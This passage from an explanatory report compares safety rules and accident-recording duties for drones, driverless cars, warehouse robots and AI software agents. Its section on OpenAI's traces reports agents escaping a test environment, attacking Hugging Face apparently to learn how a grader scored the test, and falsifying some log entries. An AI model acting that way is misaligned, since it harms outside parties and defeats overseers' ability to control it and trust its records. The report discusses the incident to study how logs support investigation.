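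### The US proposal for flights out of sight

Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that American rules, with limited exceptions, require someone to be able to see the drone. Companies that want to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) have needed case-by-case exemptions. Delivery firms can also get certificates under Part 135, the FAA's rules for small air carriers, but the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts only seven certified drone operators.

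In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of general rules for low-altitude drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The proposal covers uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveying, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

Part 108 would replace the type certificate with "airworthiness acceptance", in which the manufacturer declares that its drone meets consensus standards written by industry bodies and accepted by the FAA. This would be quicker than certifying each design, but the declaration's reliability would depend on the quality of the standard and the manufacturer's tests. For example, a standard that only required the height sensor to work in dry weather might not have exposed the fault in Amazon's drones before they flew, but one that required a drone to survive one wrong height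 reading could have.

The operator would also need approval. Smaller or lower-risk operators would need permits, while larger or higher-risk ones would need certificates and face closer oversight, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for the safety of its flights. This suits drones that mostly fly themselves, because a flight may have no pilot making the decisions. Operators would also have to train their staff and adopt cybersecurity policies, and some staff would need security checks by the Transportation Security Administration, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

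The supermarket's drone would therefore be assessed differently in the United States. Under SORA, the operator works out the risk of its own flights, and that risk determines the evidence it must provide. Part 108 relies more on rules that the FAA sets in advance for a class of operators. This should make approvals faster and more predictable, but it leaves less room to adjust the evidence for an unusual route.

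### Who has to give way

Drones have traditionally had to give way to crewed aircraft. The FAA's proposal would reverse this in some low-altitude airspace, making a crewed aircraft give way to a Part 108 drone unless one of four exceptions applied. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists them. The drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft:

- was broadcasting its position, through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
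- was in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports;
- was taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- was over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

The dispute is mainly about aircraft that don't broadcast their position, such as an old crop-duster without the equipment. More than half of the comments in the original consultation concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Many commenters objected that right-of-way priorities would change from one area to the next, and some doubted that pilots could give way to drones in practice.

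The practical objection is strong because small drones are hard to see, and a legal duty to yield does little to prevent a collision if the pilot never sees the drone. Suppose a helicopter flying at 50 metres per second meets a drone flying head-on at 30. If the pilot first sees the drone at 400 metres, they have five seconds to work out what it's doing and turn away.

A reasonable argument for the proposal is that a drone can pick up an aircraft's broadcast from several kilometres away with a light, fairly cheap receiver, while finding one that isn't broadcasting takes cameras, microphones or radar that may be heavier and less reliable. Under the proposal, a pilot could regain priority by broadcasting. At the FAA's listening sessions in January 2026, participants raised portable devices as an option for aircraft without built-in equipment. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether aircraft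 owners or drone companies should pay to prevent collisions.

If a portable device stopped broadcasting in flight without the pilot noticing, the pilot would expect the drone to yield, but the drone would receive no signal and carry on. A safer rule would give broadcasting aircraft priority and still require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, where technically feasible. This would cost drone companies more, but they are adding the new risk.

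The FAA reopened the consultation for two weeks in January 2026 to ask about right of way and these devices, including what standards they should meet and how they would alert pilots. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. Those gaps matter more if the final rule keeps the proposed right-of-way priorities, because pilots and drones would then depend on receiving each other's signals.

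The FAA sent its final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026. The text was not public at that point. Harrison (2026), writing for the helicopter industry in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, said the central question was whether the rule would keep existing airspace users equally safe. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. It had already missed a deadline set by the President, which DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, gives as 1 February and DLA Piper gives as 2 April.

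### Armed drones

SORA excludes drones that carry weapons. The US military has its own policy for these, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this before launch by choosing the area, time limit and type of target, without anyone having to approve each strike. The directive sets no fixed minimum level of judgment, so a defensive system with seconds to shoot down a missile can leave less to its operator than a drone that searches for vehicles over several hours.

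Developers have to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. If the weapon changes after testing, for example through machine learning, the military has to test it again to check that its critical safety features still work. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

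## What must a physical system record?

A safety case predicts how a machine will behave. Once the machine is in use, its records help show whether the prediction was right, especially after an accident that nobody saw. But few rules require a machine to keep a record of everything it sensed and did. Ordinary cars save a few seconds of data around a crash. Under the new UN rules, driverless cars will also have to log when the automated system was driving and save sensor data around certain events. EU law will require warehouse robots to log changes to their software, and the FAA has proposed requiring drone operators to record every flight.

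### Why machines rarely keep everything

The amount of data driverless cars produce varies a lot, but suppose one car's cameras, lidar and radar together produce 1 gigabyte a second. An hour of driving would fill 3.6 terabytes, and a 12-hour day would fill 43. Uploading that day's data at 100 megabits a second would take 40 days. The 14 seconds around a crash would come to 14 gigabytes, which the car could upload in about 19 minutes.

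A car's event data recorder constantly overwrites a temporary memory with the latest few seconds of data, because a crash can come without warning. When something triggers the recorder, it copies that data to permanent storage. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) calls the first step capturing and the second recording. The temporary memory loses its contents if the power fails, so a violent crash could destroy the most important data. The Regulation therefore requires the recorder to hold complete data after the frontal and side crash tests that the vehicle has to undergo.

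A car can keep a record of much more driving time if it stores its software's conclusions instead of the raw data. If the software tracks 100 objects and saves 100 bytes for each one ten times a second, an hour takes up 0.36 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of the raw total. But this record includes only what the software detected. If it missed a pedestrian, investigators need the images or raw lidar data to find out that someone was there.

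### What an ordinary car's recorder saves

An event data recorder (EDR) stores data such as a car's speed, steering and braking, and the state of its seat belts and airbags. UNECE's rules for cars and light vans leave out sound, video, location, date, time and information about the driver. An investigator therefore can't tell from the record alone when or where a crash happened. The recorder does store how many times the car had been switched on by the time of the crash, and gives the current total when the investigator downloads the data. If the two counts are almost the same, the crash was probably recent.

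The recorder saves an event when an airbag or other single-use restraint fires, when a pedestrian-protection device such as a pop-up bonnet deploys, or when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, lengthways or sideways. Hitting something heavy can easily change the car's speed that much, but hitting a person barely slows it. The table gives rough figures for a 2,000 kg car braking at 6 metres per second squared.

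| Event | Speed change in 150 ms | Saved, if no safety device fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a parked car of equal weight at 30 mph | 24 km/h | Yes |
| Rolls into a wall at 6 mph | 10 km/h | Yes |
| Hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph while braking | 5 km/h | No |
| Brakes and stops just short of a pedestrian | 3 km/h | No |

A car without a pop-up bonnet could therefore kill a pedestrian without its event data recorder (EDR) saving any data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a report for the UK government, also warns that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may not trigger an EDR.

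The memory must hold at least three events. If an airbag or a pedestrian protection device fired, the recorder locks the event so later ones can't overwrite it. It may overwrite unlocked events, normally starting with the oldest. If a van dents a parked car without firing an airbag, three later bumps against a loading dock could erase the record of that collision.

Some fields make little sense when nobody is driving. UNECE defines the braking field by whether the driver has pressed the pedal, so it could read "off" while a driverless car makes an emergency stop. The steering field gives the angle of the steering wheel. The Regulation doesn't require makers to add a sensor for a field their vehicle can't fill, so the record of a robotaxi without a steering wheel could lack steering data.

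### What a driverless car has to add

When no human is driving, the automated driving system "could be the only witness of a collision", according to *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) from SAE, an engineering body. SAE designed its data logger to supplement the event data recorder (EDR). The UN rules include a similar device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records in two layers.

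The first layer is a list of time-stamped events. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* lists switching the system on or off, leaving the operational design domain and starting a fallback. Chen and Hynd also list requests for a human to take over, detected collisions and severe failures. The second layer is a time series, which repeatedly records the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors over a short period around a trigger such as a collision.

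Suppose a car that can drive itself on motorways runs into thick fog with a passenger who is able to take over. The first layer might contain these events:

- 18:02:10: the passenger switches the automated system on.
- 18:31:40: the car leaves its operational design domain and asks the passenger to take over.
- 18:31:50: the passenger has not responded, and the car begins its fallback.
- 18:31:56: another vehicle hits it from behind.

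These four lines show that the automated system was still driving at the time of the collision. In Great Britain, according to Chen and Hynd, the company that got the system authorised would then be liable instead of the passenger. But the list doesn't record how thick the fog was or how hard the car braked, so the rules also require a time series.

UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 correction that requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. UNECE lists the same change for the Global Technical Regulation, whose draft had left that field blank. UNECE reports that experts amended the data-recording specifications again before the June vote, so the adopted figures may differ.

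In the fog example, images triggered by the collision would start at 18:31:49. If the fallback counts as a trigger too, as Chen and Hynd suggest, they would start at 18:31:43. Either way, they would start after the car had decided that the fog was too thick. The event list gives the time of that decision but not the view from the car.

A seven-second recording would have been enough to show what Uber's software did in Tempe after it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It would also have shown the operator looking down, if it included images of the inside of the car. Investigators could work out that she had looked down for 34 percent of the driving time only because Uber had kept a much longer recording.

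The trigger also has to produce a recording that covers the whole accident. In San Francisco, Cruise's car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. If the car had started to pull over more than seven seconds after the impact, images triggered by the collision alone would have ended before the dragging began. A UK paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs raises the related question of what a vehicle should record after it has completed its fallback. A car stopped in a live lane may still be a danger several minutes later.

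Chen and Hynd chose their data fields with the help of collision investigators, who separated the essential fields from the merely useful ones. They then justified each field by working through plausible accidents. They say the time series should help to show what happened and how the system responded. It is harder to establish why the system responded that way. EC, Germany, Netherlands, and UK's *DSSAD* (2026) includes a proposal about the field for detected objects, which would help investigators compare what the software detected with what the images show. A car that relies on a single AI model for the whole driving task may have no list of detected objects to save. Japan warns that engineers may also struggle to reproduce such a model's behaviour, so feeding it the saved images might not produce the same decision.

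The two-layer recorder began as non-binding guidance. The UN's vehicle forum endorsed the guidance in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), and its drafters later moved it into an annex of the new rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports. American carmakers don't have to fit the recorder yet. If the United States finds it can't adopt the Global Technical Regulation, it has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

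The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has raised concerns about privacy and access to the data. It also fears that DSSAD data, safety cases and incident reports will together give people who sue carmakers an extensive body of evidence. Because US courts can order companies to hand over so many documents, the Alliance expects an "unprecedented legal burden". Privacy needs a clear rule, because the images may show bystanders who never consented. The legal objection is a weaker reason to record less, because the same record could clear a carmaker by showing that a human had taken over before the crash. Without it, a court would have to rely on witnesses or on whatever data the company chose to keep.

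### Which events should start a recording?

A recorder triggered only by crashes won't capture near misses. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 30 mph brakes hard and stops just short of a child. The event data recorder (EDR) saves nothing, because the speed changes too slowly. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) may save no images either, because the car didn't hit anything, stayed within its operational design domain and needed no fallback. Yet the maker could learn almost as much from this event as from a collision.

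One possible remedy is to trigger the recorder when a collision is close. The European Commission defines time to collision as the time left before impact if nobody changes speed, given their paths. For a car travelling at 30 mph towards someone standing 13.4 metres ahead, it is one second. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a DSSAD trigger based on this measure. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal, along with a position paper from carmakers and their suppliers on the idea.

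In the Commission's tests on crash data, time to collision ranked crashes as riskier than normal driving about 83% of the time, against 88% for the distance to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is therefore useful, but normal driving is so common that false alarms could easily outnumber real near misses. If the trigger fired by mistake once every two hours and saved 14 gigabytes each time, a car driven 12 hours a day would save 84 gigabytes of useless data daily, or about 7.6 terabytes in three months. Setting the trigger to a shorter time to collision would reduce this waste but leave more near misses unrecorded.

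Manufacturers make a similar complaint about lorries and buses. A 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary two-tonne car at 80 km/h slows by less than 4 km/h, so a threshold designed for cars would miss even a very serious crash. The UN rules for heavy vehicles therefore use other triggers, including sudden deceleration, the activation of safety systems and the vehicle's last stop. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the international carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA call all three unreliable signs of a crash. They add that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that has to store time series over several months. They would rather use a detected collision together with either an airbag trigger, where fitted, or a new independent trigger.

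Their objection is reasonable if the recorder exists only to explain crashes. If it is also meant to reveal dangerous driving, some of those false alarms are worth keeping, because a lorry that brakes sharply several times a day without hitting anyone may be following other vehicles too closely. As a compromise, the recorder could save full images only after a collision and save a much smaller list of detected objects after sharp braking.

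Even a sensitive trigger can miss dangerous events, because it usually depends on the same perception software that the investigators want to check. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian it never detected, it won't calculate a time to collision or brake for them, so nothing triggers the recorder.

Random recording could catch some of these cases. Suppose each car saves 14 seconds at a random moment in every hour, or about 0.4% of its driving. If an undetected near miss happens once in 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would record one about every three weeks. Someone would still have to find it among roughly 250,000 clips, perhaps with a different detector.

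These disputes will continue after the new rules enter into force. The UN group responsible for EDRs plans to reconsider how sensitive the recorders' triggers should be and how well the data survive a crash, with a proposal due in April 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists a proposal from the Commission, Germany and the consultancy TRL on how long an EDR should record when automatic emergency braking triggers it. With that trigger, an EDR could save data from the near miss in the last row of the table above. A new group is due to take over work on the DSSAD and would have until January 2029 to draft changes.

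### Warehouse robots in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, focuses more on changes to a machine's software than on the seconds around an accident. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its settings, authorised or not. Suppose a supervisor raises our pallet robot's top speed from 1 metre per second to 2 to meet a deadline. If the robot later hits someone because its scanner's range is too short for the higher speed, the record of that change could matter more than the scanner's data.

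Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into use. The machine must keep this information for five years after the upload. For software uploaded in March 2027, the duty ends in March 2032, even if the robot is still running it. Under European Union law, a machine's lifetime lasts until its owner discards it, which could be many years later. The robot must still be able to identify the safety software it is running, but the details of the upload may no longer be stored.

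Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with different levels of autonomy must also record data about the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. This wording most clearly covers a machine that keeps learning in use. It's less clear whether it covers a person detector that the maker trained and then left unchanged. Our pallet robot, which relies on a scanner and a simple program to stop, probably falls outside it.

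The logging rules cover software changes and certain self-evolving systems, which leaves out many of the robots that workers encounter every day. For example, the rules would not clearly require a log of stops and restarts for a forklift like the one that killed a dock coordinator in 2015.

The five-year log and the one-year data serve only to show a national authority that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements, after the authority has made a reasoned request. This limit protects trade secrets and workers' privacy, since a detailed log could also show how quickly each employee works. However, the Regulation gives injured workers no right to see the data, so they would have to seek it under other laws, such as those on court evidence. The EU's AI Act sets separate logging requirements for high-risk AI systems.

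Continuous recording would be much easier for a simple robot than for a driverless car. A laser scanner that measures 1,000 distances 25 times a second, using two bytes for each, produces about 4.3 gigabytes a day. A 128-gigabyte memory card could hold almost a month of that. The cost of storage is therefore a good reason to discard most of a robotaxi's raw data, but a poor reason to discard data from a robot whose only safety sensor is a scanner.

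### Drones

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would have operators record every flight that goes beyond their sight. In Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), the list for each flight includes:

- the date, time and duration;
- the drone's registration number;
- the purpose of the flight;
- the flight path and landing place;
- the staff involved.

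Operators would also record staff training, mechanical problems, maintenance and alterations to the drone. Companies whose services keep drones apart would have to retain test data and records of software revisions. The final rule could change any of these requirements.

These records help an inspector check how a company runs its flights. The inspector could find a drone that missed its maintenance or a staff member who worked without the right training. The records are less useful for explaining a crash. After Amazon's drones cut their own motors in 2024, investigators needed to know which software the drones were running and what height their lidar had reported. A record of alterations might include the software update, but nothing on the list covers the sensor readings, so investigators would depend on whatever the manufacturer had chosen to record.

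The proposal also requires drones to broadcast Remote ID, a radio message that identifies the drone. Under the FAA's existing rules, a drone with built-in Remote ID sends this message at least once a second, giving its identity, position, height, speed and emergency status, the time, and the position of the control station. A police officer with a suitable receiver can use the control station's position to find the person responsible for a drone over a crowd.

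Remote ID makes a poor accident record because the rules don't require anyone to store the broadcasts. Even if a nearby receiver saved them, the record would have gaps, because an Amazon MK30 at full speed travels 30 metres between messages. The broadcasts also don't include what the drone detected, so they could show that two drones had flown into the same place in Tolleson, but not whether either had detected the crane.

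### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state. They argued that investigators need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. The box is called "ethical" because it is meant to help people hold the robot's makers and operators responsible, not because it judges the robot's behaviour.

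In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for recording data from social robots, such as those that help older people at home. It covers sensor readings, the robot's movements and its control decisions. It would also help investigate near misses, which recorders that respond only to crashes tend not to capture.

Their research project planned to test the idea by staging accidents in which volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. This is a sensible way to find missing data. If the investigators can't tell whether a care robot pushed someone or tried to catch them, the designers can add a force sensor and record its readings. Staged accidents are weaker evidence about what happens in real ones, because a real fire may damage the recorder or a company may be reluctant to hand it over.

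Continuous recording also raises a harder privacy problem in a home than in a warehouse. A care robot with a camera could film someone washing or taking medicine, and keep the footage in case of an accident, even if none ever happens. Designers could reduce this risk by encrypting the data, deleting it after a few days and storing body positions instead of images. Each of these measures would leave accident investigators with less evidence or make it harder to get.

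The table compares the records. The image window comes from the April 2026 correction, and the entries for Part 108 and the ethical black box are proposals.

| Record | Trigger | Content | Retention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed change above 8 km/h in 150 ms; airbag or pedestrian protection fires | Speed, steering, braking, restraints | Until retrieval or overwriting; locked after serious crashes | Depends on national or regional law |
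| DSSAD events | System on or off, takeover request, domain exit, fallback, collision | Time-stamped list | A defined period | Authorised parties |
| DSSAD time series | Collision and certain other events | Vehicle motion, sensor information, images from 7 s before to 7 s after | A defined period | Authorised parties |
| Machinery: software log | Intervention or upload of safety software | Intervention data and software versions | 5 years after upload | National authority, on reasoned request |
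| Machinery: decision data | Safety-related decisions by certain self-evolving systems | Data on how the system decided | 1 year after collection | National authority, on reasoned request |
| Part 108 records | Every flight, repair, alteration and training course | Flight path, times, staff, maintenance | Depends on the final rule | Operator and FAA |
| Remote ID | None; at least one message a second in flight | Identity, position, speed, control station | No duty to store | Anyone in range with a receiver |
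| Ethical black box | None; continuous | Sensor readings, movements, control decisions | Not settled | Accident investigators |

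## What must a software agent record, and which duties carry over to robots?

A software agent works mostly with text, so a company can record almost everything the agent does, whereas a driverless car produces more data than it can keep. Engineers call the log of a single task a trace. In the trace below, an agent sends our pallet robot to the loading dock.

| Time | Line | Entry |
|---|---|---|
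| 10:14:02.1 | Instruction | Clerk 12: take pallet 318 to the loading dock |
| 10:14:02.2 | Model version | Agent 3.2 |
| 10:14:05.8 | Reasoning text | Pallet 318 is in aisle 4. Robot 7 is free and closest. |
| 10:14:06.0 | Tool call | Send robot 7 with pallet 318 to the dock |
| 10:14:06.1 | Permission | Allowed: this agent may dispatch robots 1 to 12 |
| 10:14:06.4 | Result | Job accepted |
| 10:15:13.0 | Result | Job failed: robot stopped |

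These lines take up less than a kilobyte. At 10,000 jobs a day, a year of such traces would take up less than 4 gigabytes, about as much as a driverless car's sensors might produce in four seconds. Agents that work on one task for hours or days leave much longer traces.

If something goes wrong, an investigator can compare the instruction with the tool call to check whether the agent did what the clerk asked. The model version helps the investigator find other jobs that a faulty update may have affected, and the permission line shows whether the agent had the right to dispatch the robot. The reasoning text gives an apparent reason for choosing robot 7, but it is weaker evidence than the other lines because a language model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its choice.

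### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't require any of these lines for most agents, because its logging rules cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and managing workers. Updating stock records isn't on the list, but assigning tasks to warehouse workers according to their past speed would be covered. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself the product, provided that the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

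Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for these logs:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or changes large enough to count as a substantial modification;
- helping the provider, usually the system's maker, to monitor it after release;
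- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide what to log based on the system's purpose and risk assessment, as AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains.

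If the agent in the table also assigned tasks to workers, it would be high-risk. Its provider could hardly leave out the tool calls and results, because those are the events most likely to harm someone. The provider would also need the model version to recognise a substantial modification. The deployer would probably need the instruction and the permission to monitor the agent. The case for requiring the reasoning text is the weakest, since a provider could argue that the other records are enough to identify a risk.

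If the agent isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require any of the seven lines, though they are good practice. Other laws may require some of the same information. For example, accounting rules apply to a payment whether a clerk or an agent makes it.

Even a complete technical trace may not be enough when people and AI work together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from poor supervision, which ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. For instance, the trace might show that a supervisor approved the robot's job but not whether they had read the request. This is a useful criticism of current logs, but it is less clear that they break the law, because Article 12 largely lets the provider choose which events to log.

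Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) gives the deployer the same duty. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so most of the work falls to whoever hosts the agent, whether that is the provider or the warehouse.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. That could happen soon if the provider keeps replacing the underlying model.

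Technical standards may give providers more detailed instructions. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard still in preparation, covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Standards bodies voted on an earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft.

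A European companion, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for details. Its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard, so companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft separates changes inside a system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as different users or surroundings. That distinction matters more for a robot than for an agent that edits a database.

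### What investigators learned from OpenAI's traces

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, on the same day as a 91-page independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent analysis shows in unusual detail what investigators can and can't learn from traces.

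Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation relied mainly on two sets of records. One contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. The other contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

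The researchers reconstructed several days of events from these records. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The reasoning text also helped them infer that the attack was mainly meant to find out how an automated program scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. This would have been much harder to infer from tool calls alone.

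OpenAI held all the records on its own computers, but they still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the researchers had to reconstruct some timestamps. OpenAI had also replaced a shared server during an earlier security repair, which erased the messages stored on it. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale.

There were also far too many records for three people to read in six days on site, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. They ran on a model that had taken part in the incident, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A company that records everything therefore still needs a reliable way to examine those records.

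METR had already urged AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The logs would list failures across many tasks, much like the crash reports driverless car companies file with NHTSA.

### When a robot hits a shelf

The last line of the pallet robot's trace gives the job's result as "robot stopped". Suppose the robot stopped because it hit a shelf.

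The robot was travelling at 2 metres per second and began to brake 2.2 metres from the shelf. On a dry floor it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it would have stopped after 2 metres. But someone had spilt detergent, and on the wet floor it braked at only 0.8 metres per second squared. It needed 2.5 metres to stop, and hit the shelf at about 0.7 metres per second.

The trace contains nothing from the 67 seconds between the robot accepting the job and reporting the failure. A laser scanner that measures 25 times a second would have completed about 1,700 scans in that time. A more helpful message from the robot, such as "collision in aisle 4", would still give only the place and time.

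To find the cause, an investigator needs the wheel speed, the brake commands and the scanner's distance readings. On a slippery floor, the wheels slow down faster than the robot. With a worn brake and good grip, the wheels and the robot slow down together. If the brake command came late, the fault is probably in the software or its settings. Each cause needs a different fix, but all three accidents could leave the same seven-line trace.

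The log of software changes that the EU Machinery Regulation requires wouldn't explain this accident either, because nobody had changed the software, but it could help rule out a recent update as the cause.

### How the two kinds of log differ

| | Software agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | One action, such as a tool call | One measurement, repeated many times a second |
| Timing | Correct order; seconds are often enough | Milliseconds, on clocks that agree |
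| Surroundings | Text and files the agent read, which a log can copy exactly | Only what the sensors detected |
| Replay | Rerun the task with saved inputs | Rerun the software with saved sensor data |
| Surviving a crash | Another computer can hold the log | The recorder may be in the accident |
| Tampering | The agent may be able to falsify entries | Mostly a risk from people with access |
| Bystanders' privacy | People mentioned in the text | Anyone within range of the cameras |

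Small timing errors rarely matter in an agent's trace as long as the lines are in the right order. Wijk and colleagues could work with reconstructed timestamps because the events they studied lasted for days. If the clocks on the pallet robot's scanner and wheel sensor differed by a tenth of a second, the robot's apparent position would shift by 20 centimetres at full speed. An investigator could mistake that error for a wheel slipping.

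How often the robot records also matters. If it saved its wheel speed once a second, it would have only one or two readings from the 1.6 seconds when it was braking. Tool calls don't have this problem, because each one either happened or didn't.

A software agent's surroundings are easier to record than a robot's because they are mostly digital. If the agent read a stock record before acting, the trace can include an exact copy, which remains useful after someone changes the original. The robot's log can't include the detergent in the same way. Its wheel and scanner readings suggest that the floor was slippery, but only a photograph or a witness could show why.

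Engineers can test a correction by replaying the saved scans through a new version of the robot's software to check whether it would have braked earlier. But if the new version brakes half a second earlier, the robot would be somewhere else by the next scan, and the remaining scans would no longer match its position. The engineers then need a simulator, and have to guess how slippery the floor was. A new version of a software agent may also make a different tool call from the one recorded, but engineers can often run that call on a copy of the database. They may need to repeat the test several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input.

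A software agent can send each line of its trace to another computer as soon as it acts, so earlier lines survive if the agent crashes. A robot could do the same over wifi, but if it sent its data once a second and a collision cut its power, up to a second of data would be missing, and investigators would need that part most. A robot therefore also needs an onboard recorder that can withstand a collision. Logs stored on another computer can still be lost, as OpenAI's replaced server shows, so companies also have to protect logs from routine deletion.

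The same method of detecting log tampering works equally well for software agents and robots. The recorder adds a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later alters an entry, its code no longer matches, and recalculating the codes from that entry onward produces a different final code. An independent party that holds a copy of the original final code can then detect the change.

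The codes don't help if an entry was false when it was written. For an agent, a company can compare the trace with a separate log kept by the system that carried out the tool call. For a robot, the company can check one sensor against another. For example, wheel readings that show a standstill are suspicious if the scanner shows the shelf getting closer.

Privacy is harder to protect when the robot has cameras. A company can search a software agent's trace for customers' names and replace them with numbers, but if it blurs the faces in a robot's images, it may lose evidence of whether an injured person was looking at the robot. A scanner that records only distances avoids most of this problem.

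### Which law covers robots

The AI Act was originally going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B, where products remain mainly under their own laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

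The new Regulation requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure that parts of the AI Act "are reflected", including Article 12 on logging, Article 19 on how long providers keep logs, and the articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act but doesn't have to copy its wording, so it could write logging rules that suit machines that move.

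Not every robot with a trained model will have to follow these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the same Regulation, explains that an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. Operating inside a regulated product isn't enough by itself. A model that only chooses routes to save battery power would normally fall outside the definition if its failure couldn't endanger anyone.

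A person detector that makes the pallet robot slow down early is harder to classify. It could be a safety component because its purpose is to reduce risk, even though the scanner still stops the robot if the detector fails. But it would count as high-risk only if the law also required an outside body to assess the product.

The list of articles to reflect leaves out Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to keep logs. This is understandable, since the Machinery Regulation mainly concerns companies that make, import and sell machines. But it could leave a gap if, for example, a robot stores its log on a memory card and the warehouse never sends the data to the maker. A rule modelled on Article 19 might not require the maker to keep a log it doesn't control, and the warehouse would have no matching duty under the new machinery rules. The Commission could reduce this gap by requiring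 the robot itself to retain its log for a minimum period.

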